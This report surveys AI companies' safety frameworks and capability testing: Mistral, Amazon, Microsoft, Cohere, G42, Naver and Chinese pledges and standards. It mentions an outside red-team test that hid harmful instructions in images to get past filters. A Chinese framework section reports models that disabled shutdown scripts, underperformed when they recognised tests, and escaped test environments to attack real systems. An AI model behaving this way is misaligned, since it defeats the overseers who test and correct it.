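Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, has disclosed less than xAI. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and the whole EU Code of Practice in July 2025, but outsiders have found no safety framework and no results from dangerous capability tests. Its leaders have argued publicly that such tests address the wrong problem.

### What Mistral's chief executive says about the risk

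Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, has long dismissed catastrophic AI risk as speculation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he told the investor Elad Gil in 2024 that the debate about existential risk, including the claim that language models can help people make bioweapons, was ill defined and had little scientific evidence behind it. In April that year, Fortune (2024) reported his remark that big technology companies had a "very religious" fascination with AI that outsmarts humans. In February 2026, he told Le Monde that extreme risks were "still science fiction" (*CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*).

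Mensch thinks some large companies exaggerate these dangers to win regulations that would lock out smaller competitors. That could be true of some of them, but Mistral has a commercial interest too. It gives away the parameters of many of its models, so strict rules on releasing dangerous models could hurt it more than they would hurt a company that keeps its models closed.

In the Le Monde interview, Mensch said the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and he called chatbots potential "thought control instruments". This is close to harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers that the EU Code requires signatories to assess. Google DeepMind tests for it by running studies that measure whether its models change people's beliefs. The Future of Life Institute found no such test for Mistral Large 3, the company's flagship model of December 2025, so Mistral has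 not published results even on the danger that Mensch takes most seriously.

### The case for regulating uses

Mensch's main argument is that a language model is a general tool, so governments should regulate what people do with it. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in November 2023 (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He compared models to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware. Governments ban the malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate the language.

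On the podcast Unsupervised Learning, Mensch explained how this might work. According to TubeGraph's summary of the interview, he wants regulators to treat AI as a product safety issue and pressure the companies that build applications. Those companies would then demand safer models from developers like Mistral.

This view has strengths. The same model can be harmless in a translation app and dangerous in a medical device, and the company that builds the product knows which it is. That company can test for the failures that matter to its customers, whereas a model developer has to guess what they are. Mensch's scepticism about bioweapons also had some support in 2024, when the early uplift studies, including Meta's, found no significant increase in risk over an internet search.

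Product safety works best when failures hurt the buyer. A bank that buys a chatbot will insist that it give correct account balances, but has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger build a chemical weapon. And when someone downloads an open-weight model to plan an attack, there is no application maker between the developer and the user for a regulator to pressure.

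The comparison with C also assumes that models don't give enough help to matter, which is what a capability test is supposed to find out. Unlike a programming language, a model may be able to explain to a novice why an experiment failed. The evidence on whether models give enough help to matter has changed since 2024, as Meta's "high" rating for Muse Spark shows.

Mistral's leaders also defend open weights. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," Mensch told TIME. "I only see benefits." Mistral has argued that its open approach makes application developers trust it more, according to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. Open weights do make a model easier to study, because researchers can examine its parameters and retrain it without asking permission. But they can only do this after release, when the developer can no longer recall the model, and openness doesn't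 ensure that anyone will run the expensive tests. Developers therefore shouldn't use openness as a reason to skip their own testing, though it is a good reason to welcome testing by others.

### From opposing the AI Act's model rules to signing the Code

Mensch wrote his statement about engines at a critical point in the negotiations over the EU AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the large general models that other companies use to build applications. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. Mistral had good access to the French government because Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of its founding advisers.

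It is unclear how much Mistral influenced the French position. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect and might have opposed the rules without any lobbying. Still, Mistral in its public argument and the three governments in their proposal both favored few or no binding duties on the models themselves.

The final compromise, in December 2023, gave Mistral part of what it wanted. The Act regulates general-purpose models but requires evaluations for severe dangers only for those with systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless their models pose systemic risk.

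Mistral later became less hostile to the law, at least in public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mensch said in 2025 that the Act was far from ideal but workable, and that regulation wasn't Europe's biggest problem. He also called for a pause to the Act in the same month that Mistral signed the Code. Signing the Code and calling for a pause aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a company can oppose a law and still want the simplest way to comply with it.

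Signing the Seoul commitments is harder to reconcile with Mensch's views, because thresholds for severe risks apply to a model regardless of how it is used. But Mistral risked little by signing, since there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

### What Mistral has published

Six months after METR's December 2025 list, Mistral still seemed to have no safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found none in evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, more than two years after Mistral promised one.

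Mistral AI's news page lists about 80 posts between September 2023 and 24 August 2026. None of the titles announces a safety framework or a report on dangerous capabilities. Titles are imperfect evidence, because a developer can mention a test in the middle of a launch announcement, but a full framework would normally get its own post, as Mistral's contribution to an environmental standard for AI did in July 2025.

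Mistral has also worked on content moderation, which is a different kind of safety work from dangerous capability testing. It launched a moderation service in November 2024, and in August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that classifies text and images as safe or unsafe. It has also committed to a set of principles for preventing child sexual abuse (Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention*).

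Mistral AI's *Usage Policy*, which begins from the principle that "technology should be as neutral as possible", also has a large gap. It doesn't apply to Mistral's open-source models or to products that customers run on their own computers, where Mistral has the least control over misuse.

The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that Large 3 had been tested for any of the five risks it checked: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and manipulation. It also found no uplift study and no account of how Mistral tries to draw out a model's full abilities. Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, where it could have described unpublished work. It scored 0.33 out of 4.3 overall, the lowest of the nine companies in the index.

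The institute did not grade Mistral Medium 3.5, a newer open-weight model from 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms and policies, the model card describes what the model can do, how to access it and what it costs. ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety* says the card makes organisations that deploy the model mainly responsible for safety controls suited to their own uses. ConductAtlas warns that it paraphrased this clause and partly inferred its meaning, so the exact wording may differ.

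This division of responsibility fits Mensch's view of models as general tools. It is reasonable for risks that depend on the application, such as bad advice from a medical chatbot. But under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it for severe dangers and can't pass that duty to its customers.

### Untested or unpublished?

The lack of published results doesn't show that Mistral runs no tests, because the Code mostly lets signatories report to the AI Office alone. Mistral could have written a framework, tested Large 3 for all four dangers and reported everything to the office without outsiders seeing any of it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a similar limit on its grades, which rely mostly on public information and can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

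Mistral may also have had no legal duty to test some of its models. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time. Under the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it would pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations only if Mistral trained it on more than about 41 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 41 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³ tokens

That is more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral has not said how many tokens it used, so outsiders can't settle the question. The older Mistral Large 2, which uses all of its 123 billion parameters at once, would pass the threshold if it was trained on about 14 trillion tokens. But Mistral released that model in July 2024, so the company has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

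Mistral's silence about Large 3 therefore has three plausible explanations. The company may have tested the model and reported the results privately, decided that the law did not require any tests, or neglected a legal duty. Public evidence can't rule out any of them. The AI Office should know which is correct, since a developer has to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold.

The Seoul commitments required a public framework, so a confidential report to the AI Office can't meet them, though it might satisfy the AI Act. Having models behind the frontier is a weak excuse, since Naver, whose models were also behind it, published a framework within weeks of signing.

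### Enkrypt AI's test of two Pixtral models

The best-known outside test of Mistral's models for dangerous output came from Enkrypt AI, an American security company, in May 2025. It tested Pixtral-Large and Pixtral 12B, which can process both images and text. Davies reported in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation content than OpenAI* that the testers used 500 specially designed prompts, including harmful instructions hidden in image files. A filter that checks only what the user types could miss such instructions.

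Enkrypt claimed that the Mistral models were 18 to 40 times more likely than competing models to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. It also claimed that Pixtral-Large produced child sexual exploitation material at 60 times the rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Enkrypt AI (2025) reported one case in which the models described how to modify the nerve agent VX to last longer in the environment.

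A ratio like this can sound more precise than it is, because it doesn't show how often either model gave dangerous answers. If a competing model answered 2 per cent of the prompts dangerously, a model 40 times worse would do so for 80 per cent, which would suggest that Mistral's safeguards barely worked. If the competitor's rate were only 0.1 per cent, the other model's would be 4 per cent, which would suggest that the safeguards usually worked.

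The test also measured refusals under attack, not capability. Enkrypt's results are good reason to think Mistral's safeguards were weaker than its American competitors', but they can't show how much the models would help someone make a weapon.

Enkrypt AI also had a commercial interest in the result. It recommended continuous red teaming, safety training, guardrails and real-time monitoring, the kind of work that AI security companies sell. Its findings may still be correct, but an independent group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figures.

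Mistral's response was about child safety. A spokesperson told Davies that the company had a "zero tolerance policy", would examine the report in detail and was partnering with the child-protection non-profit Thorn on red teaming. Thorn said it was not then working with Mistral on any red teaming, although the two were in discussions. Mistral has since withdrawn both Pixtral models from its range.

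### Why Mistral published so little

Mistral has few ties to the AI safety community, though it has had contact with people who worry about catastrophic risk. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and the French think tank Ifri invited him to discuss systemic risks with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned about AI catastrophe. His case suggests that staff who change companies don't always spread testing. People who leave a developer with strong ties to the AI safety community may take its technical skills with them without sharing its concerns.

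Mistral did not publish a framework after its competitors did, either. Its market may be part of the reason. Mensch told Sifted in 2023 that many European customers would not want to rely on American providers. Customers who choose Mistral because it is European may care less whether its safety documents match those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Legal requirements fit the pattern better and may partly explain the differences in disclosure between the three companies. California's SB 53 makes Meta and xAI publish summaries of their risk assessments, but it probably doesn't cover Mistral, and the EU rules mostly require private reports. However, Meta and xAI had both published test results before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't explain the whole difference.

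Mistral's models are also weaker than the best American ones, which gives it less reason to expect an alarming result. A weaker open-weight model can still be dangerous, but its developer may feel less pressure to prove that it isn't. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index mainly by the strength of their models, but also included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

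Mistral's growth could help distinguish between these explanations. If the company becomes large enough for SB 53 to cover it, it will have to publish much more. If Mistral published detailed results soon afterwards, that would suggest it had already been testing privately, or could start testing quickly once a law required it to publish.

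## Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver and G42

Unlike Mistral, these six companies kept their promise to publish a safety framework, so they can show whether a published framework leads to testing. They published their frameworks after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so readers can check them for signs of copying. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud services, Nvidia sells chips, Cohere sells language models to businesses, Naver is South Korea's leading search company, and G42 is an AI group in Abu Dhabi. Amazon seems to be the only one that has published detailed tests of named models against its own thresholds, though the others may have tested privately.

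### Amazon's framework and its first tests

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets one threshold for each of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can give "expert-level, interactive instruction" that goes materially beyond public sources and would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Because the threshold concerns help to non-experts, a model that greatly helped a trained chemist could still fall below it. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold unless adequate safeguards are in place. It also promises "maximal capability evaluations", which are meant to find the most a model can do.

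Amazon reported its first results in July 2025, about two months after it released Nova Premier, then its most capable model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model was safe to release, but the biology results were less reassuring. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave the model 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts graded each response. The model answered 78 prompts directly, including 44 that experts had marked as prompts it should definitely refuse, a failure rate of 61 per cent. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

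Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold, though the test had no comparison group using only the internet.

Nova Premier did no better than its predecessor on 40 hacking challenges. However, Krishna and colleagues attributed some of its failures to safety training and content filters, which in one case stopped the model before it could write a working exploit. The low score therefore partly reflects refusals rather than a lack of ability. METR, which reviewed the tests of automated AI research, found that filters had also been active in some of those trials, and recommended repeating certain tests without them. It still judged the model to be below the research threshold, because every solution it checked either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution.

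### Amazon's uplift studies

Amazon's next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), reported that the newer model scored 29 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the expert average but far below Muse Spark or Grok 4. On *Cybench*, it solved 10 per cent of the challenges unaided and 15 per cent with guidance. METR again judged the model to be below the research threshold, this time mainly from transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied.

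Nemesys also ran an uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. The model improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks, and Amazon responded with stronger filters and monitoring. Nemesys judged the model below the overall weapons threshold. Amazon's report covers the study in one paragraph and doesn't give group sizes or effect sizes.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by staff at Amazon and Nemesys, provides the missing kind of detail for an unnamed model. The researchers recruited 527 people, most of whom had taken a relevant science course but had not completed a degree in the field. The nuclear part of the study had no minimum requirement. Participants wrote plans for a fictitious attacker with a limited budget. One group planned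 with internet search on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another used only internet search, and a third had the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

The study could therefore measure uplift both in writing a plan from scratch and in improving an existing one. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same measure rose in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its range.

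| Type of weapon | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level for instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical row shows that experts often rated the model's instruction highly, but participants with the model did not produce materially better plans than a control group with a search engine. Without the control group, readers could have taken the high ratings as evidence that the model improved the plans.

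The rule for material uplift is strict, which makes a finding of no uplift more likely. A model that greatly helped people start a plan but not revise one would not count, although a real attacker might only need help starting. The revision comparison, however, could overstate uplift. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

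The unnamed model may be Nova 2.0 Lite, since the contractor and the radiological finding are the same, but the numbers of participants don't match. If it is, the two papers are hard to reconcile, because the radiological results met every criterion that Gupta and colleagues set, while Amazon's January report placed the model below the overall threshold. The January result may describe the model after Amazon had added safeguards. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon retrained the model they tested and updated its filters before wider deployment, and that it no longer exceeded the criteria when retested.

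Of these six companies, Amazon provides the best evidence that a framework can lead to serious testing. Within 18 months of publishing its threshold, Amazon had turned it into measurable criteria, paid for a large trial and changed a model because of the result.

### Microsoft's two versions

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and rates each danger as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. If it can't reduce a higher rating to medium, it promises to pause development and deployment.

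Microsoft first screens its most advanced models on general abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It tests a model for dangerous capabilities only if the screening finds "frontier capabilities". This deeper assessment includes adversarial testing, fine-tuning and, where appropriate, outside experts. The 2025 framework defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one general ability, or better performance than them in most. Under this framework, Microsoft could therefore skip the weapons and cyber tests for a model that only matched its best competitors.

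Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) no longer includes that definition. Its change log links the update to the EU Code of Practice and the laws of New York and California. Microsoft now screens any model that those laws cover, whereas the earlier automatic trigger for screening was 10²⁶ operations. It also added two dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which it defines almost exactly as the Code does. Neither has a threshold yet, because Microsoft is still researching how to test for them.

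Other changes made the framework looser. Microsoft had promised to repeat its deeper assessments at least every six months, but now repeats them only when a deployed model's risk changes materially. Microsoft still considers how much a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, which was also a weakness of Meta's first framework.

Neither version reports a result for a named model. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes wider internal evaluation and new partnerships with government institutes, but it doesn't report what the tests found.

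### Nvidia and Cohere

Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* grades models from MR1 to MR5, partly by how independently they act. The grade determines who must approve the risk assessment. The head of the business unit approves it at MR4, and an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, approves it at MR5. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. But METR found that it has no capability thresholds, so it doesn't specify what result should stop a release.

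Cohere rejects the idea that its framework should focus on catastrophe. Cohere (2025) presented the document as fulfilling a promise made in Seoul, and wrote in the announcement, "We are not focused on speculative risks." Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) has much of the usual form, with procedures for identifying and reducing risks, but it mostly covers protecting models, customer data and business systems. It sets no capability thresholds.

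Cohere's argument is somewhat persuasive. A model that a bank uses to search its own documents is much more likely to leak customer data than to help build a bioweapon. Cohere also sells mainly to organisations with contracts and security staff, and these customers are easier to hold responsible than anonymous members of the public.

The argument is weaker for customers who run Cohere's models on their own computers. Cohere points out that it has no access to their data or computing environments, which protects privacy but also means it can't monitor for misuse. It has also released the parameters of several models for research, so businesses are not the only users. Most importantly, after Cohere called the risks speculative, Amazon and Meta both found signs that their own models could help cause a catastrophe. Cohere's models may well be too weak to raise the same concern, but a capability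 test would be better evidence of that than the type of customer.

Cohere has signed the EU Code, so it will have to test for dangerous capabilities if it puts a model with systemic risk on the European market.

### G42 and Naver

G42 and Naver wrote frameworks for severe risks although their models were well behind the best American ones. G42 announced thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making. If a model approached a threshold, the company would add safeguards, change the model or limit its deployment. G42 also promised annual external reviews and a public transparency report. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had set up a governance board under its chief responsible AI officer.

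G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* credits METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, with helping to develop it. This is direct evidence that the safety community influenced a company with otherwise weak ties to it. METR also offers a template for this kind of developer, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which starts with preliminary tests that take few resources and adds harder ones as models improve. G42 had commercial reasons to accept the help. It gained from looking like a responsible partner because Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 and it needed American permission to buy advanced chips.

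Naver's first framework dates from 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit. Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) says the company was developing its approach in line with global trends. The framework covered misuse and loss of control, and in its announcement Naver described loss of control as "severe disempowerment of the human species", a more dramatic description than Amazon or Microsoft used for any risk. Naver already had some contact with the international debate, as it says it took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit (Naver, 2024).

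According to METR, Naver set a schedule for testing but no capability thresholds. DT Next's *Naver unveils AI safety framework to respond to possible risks* reported that the company planned to assess its most capable systems every three months. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) replaced the first version in July 2026. Lee's *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (2026) reports that the new version covers services and users as well as models. This makes sense for a company that is adding AI to search and shopping, but it moves the framework closer to ordinary product safety.

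### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. All but Microsoft had strong ties to the AI safety community. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The Forum gives its members a place to share test methods and publishes common guidance, so it is a likely way for them to copy each other's practices.

Amazon's framework shows the clearest signs of drawing on the Forum's work. It cites a Forum brief to define an uplift study, and again to distinguish testing a model's full abilities from testing its safeguards. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that it draws on the Forum's reports, including the one on risks and thresholds.

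The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and autonomous behaviour. Microsoft's first framework covers the same three dangers, and Amazon's list is close. The report came out about four months after both frameworks, so it can't have caused the similarity. Earlier discussions within the Forum could have, but those aren't public.

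The Forum can't explain the other four frameworks, because Nvidia, Cohere, Naver and G42 are not among its six members.

### Signs of copying

As the Seoul count showed, many of the later frameworks contain parts that METR had already found in those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amazon's framework follows the same order as DeepMind's announcement: identify critical capabilities, test for them, then apply safeguards. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" also resembles DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels".

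A shared order is weak evidence of copying, however, because it is a natural way to manage risk and the Seoul commitments included much the same steps. Shared details that a company could easily have chosen differently, such as Naver's testing schedule, are better evidence. Naver planned to assess its systems every three months, and also whenever a system's performance had increased sixfold. A month earlier, DeepMind had announced tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Nothing about the risks requires either number, so Naver probably took both from DeepMind.

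Microsoft's weapons thresholds are similarly close to those in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The table paraphrases the two highest levels.

| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | An expert could develop a new type of threat, or someone with basic training could create a known one | An expert gets meaningful help to develop and deliver a new threat, or a medium-skilled person gets it for a known one |
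| Critical | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, anyone could create a known one, or the model could make a new one without human help | An expert gets meaningful help to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model greatly lowers the barriers to a known one for a low-skilled person |

Both companies use the same names for all four levels. At each level in the table, both describe an expert making something new and a less skilled person making something known. In both, the new threat is worse at "critical" than at "high", and the second person is less skilled. Microsoft is much more likely to have copied this scheme than to have arrived at it independently.

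Microsoft also changed some of what it borrowed. It raised the threshold by mostly requiring that a model help with delivering a weapon as well as making one, and it left out the case of a model that works without human help. But its promise to pause development of a model that stays "high" after safeguards is stricter than OpenAI's rule. OpenAI has since reduced its scheme to two levels, "high" and "critical", as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes, but Microsoft still had all four in 2026.

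These similarities don't show how the ideas spread. Microsoft could have learned OpenAI's approach from the published document, through its investment in OpenAI, or through the Forum. Amazon's case is even less clear, because it thanked METR for feedback on its framework, and METR had also advised Anthropic and G42. Some of the similarities may come from shared advisers rather than from companies copying each other.

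## Chinese industry pledges and national standards

As of December 2025, METR had found no Chinese developer with a published safety framework like Amazon's or Microsoft's. But 17 Chinese companies had signed a domestic safety pledge a year earlier, and a government standards committee had started writing guidance on catastrophic risks. The pledge resembles the Seoul commitments but includes no risk thresholds or promise to halt. China requires companies to test their models before release, though mainly for political and social content.

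### Who writes the rules

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy overseen by China's industry ministry, runs the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance, the consortium that organised the pledge. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the alliance's working groups produced voluntary recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

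The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, oversees TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association had no dedicated staff or budget and mainly represented China in international discussions.

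### The pledge of December 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. The signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both this pledge and the Seoul commitments. The table compares the two, using AGORA's archived copy of the Seoul text.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
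|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general |
| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Name a responsible leader and set up specialist teams |
| Testing | Internal and external red teaming for "severe and novel threats" | Red teaming before release or update, with priority for reasoning, decision-making and fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
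| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk is intolerable and check how close a model is | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk can't be kept below the thresholds | Nothing |
| Publication | A safety framework by the next summit | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks, with no set document or deadline |
| Security | Protect the parameters of unreleased models | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
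| Open-weight models | Nothing specific | "Appropriate" safety measures |

Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese pledge covers all of a company's models, so a signatory can't excuse itself by saying its models are behind the frontier.

The pledge's testing clause is much weaker on catastrophic risk. A company could keep the promise by checking whether its model gives sound medical and legal advice, without testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A company could also treat the "baselines" as thresholds, but the pledge doesn't specify what they should measure or what happens when a model crosses one. Because the pledge requires no specific document and sets no deadline, outsiders can't easily tell which companies broke it.

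The Chinese pledge and the Seoul commitments are similar enough that Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired the pledge. In both, companies promise to do red teaming, to share information about what their models can and can't do and where people should use them, and to use AI to address society's great challenges. The people behind the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so at least some of those companies probably knew about the commitments early on.

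Singer suggests that the pledge left out red lines because the government wanted to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. This is plausible, but the alliance may also have wanted a text that 17 very different companies would sign. The pledge left out the parts of the Seoul commitments that could most directly delay a product.

### The revision of July 2025

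CAICT and several partners announced a revised pledge in Shanghai in July 2025, this time under CnAISDA's name. CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* ("China AI safety commitments framework", 2025) has the full text, which adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios".

The revision also removed the companies' 2024 promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. That promise was the closest the pledge came to addressing loss of control, and the new text has no equivalent. It still has no thresholds, no halting clause and no deadline for publication. CAICT promised to work with signatories on disclosure and testing to put the pledge into practice.

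It is unclear how many companies support the revised version. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, but its absence means little if a reader who commented on their article is right. The reader wrote that nobody had signed the revised version yet because it was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had reported in July 2025 on how they carried out the first pledge.

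### TC260's safety governance framework

TC260 has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, one each September since 2024. The first version already addressed catastrophic risks. In it, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself and seeks power, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. The first version also covered the danger that AI could help people obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

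The 2025 version went further on both dangers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) called the passage on weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably acquire knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses during training. Among other measures, TC260 proposed excluding sensitive data on such weapons from training. That could help, but a developer would still need to test the model's capabilities to know whether it had worked. For loss of control, TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for emergencies. It also recommended a national system for assessing AI safety and warned that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

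The third version came out on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last of these closely matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face that July. TC260 concluded that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable, a problem that Apollo Research also raised about Muse Spark.

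The framework covers much more than catastrophic risks. TC260 lists foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety risk, and OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, points out that the list also includes "cognitive warfare" and threats to the state's ideology. TC260 grades a system's risk partly by where and how widely people use it, whereas the thresholds in most Western frameworks depend mainly on what a model can do.

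None of the three versions is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use the latest one as a benchmark. The first version offers a precedent. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 drafted a plan within four months to turn it into technical standards, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in 2025. Alibaba and Huawei helped write the second version, so at least those two developers know which risks concern TC260.

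### Binding rules and content tests

China's newest rules on loss of control are about agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The government has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, founder of the research group Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

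A general Chinese AI law was still at the research stage in September 2026, according to NDTV. At that point, no binding Chinese rule seems to have required developers to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack.

The rules on content are much more specific. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. TC260 set out the details in February 2024. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five categories, which include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than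 5 per cent of the second.

TC260 did mention catastrophic risks in that document. It told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to misuse for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it didn't set a test for any of these risks.

The state's newer testing project seems to have the same priorities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark. Its six headings are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's content rules, so it may well use the same list.

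Chinese developers therefore have plenty of practice at testing before release. They have question banks and staff who write and grade tests, and their regulator can keep a product off the market. The regulator could add questions about weapons fairly easily, but the test would still measure whether a model refuses to answer, not what it is capable of. This is a particular problem in China, where many leading models are open-weight. A company can pass the content test with the help of filters in its own app, but people who download the model's parameters don't get those filters.

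### The framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and the research group Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework. Neither organization is a large commercial developer. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains the framework and applies it to 18 Chinese and foreign models.

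The framework has two kinds of limit: red lines, which are outcomes the two organisations consider intolerable, and yellow lines, which are early warnings defined by concrete scenarios that could contribute to such outcomes. Assessors draw the lines by looking at where people deploy the model, who or what poses the threat, and which ability makes the harm possible. The result puts the model in one of three zones.

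| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

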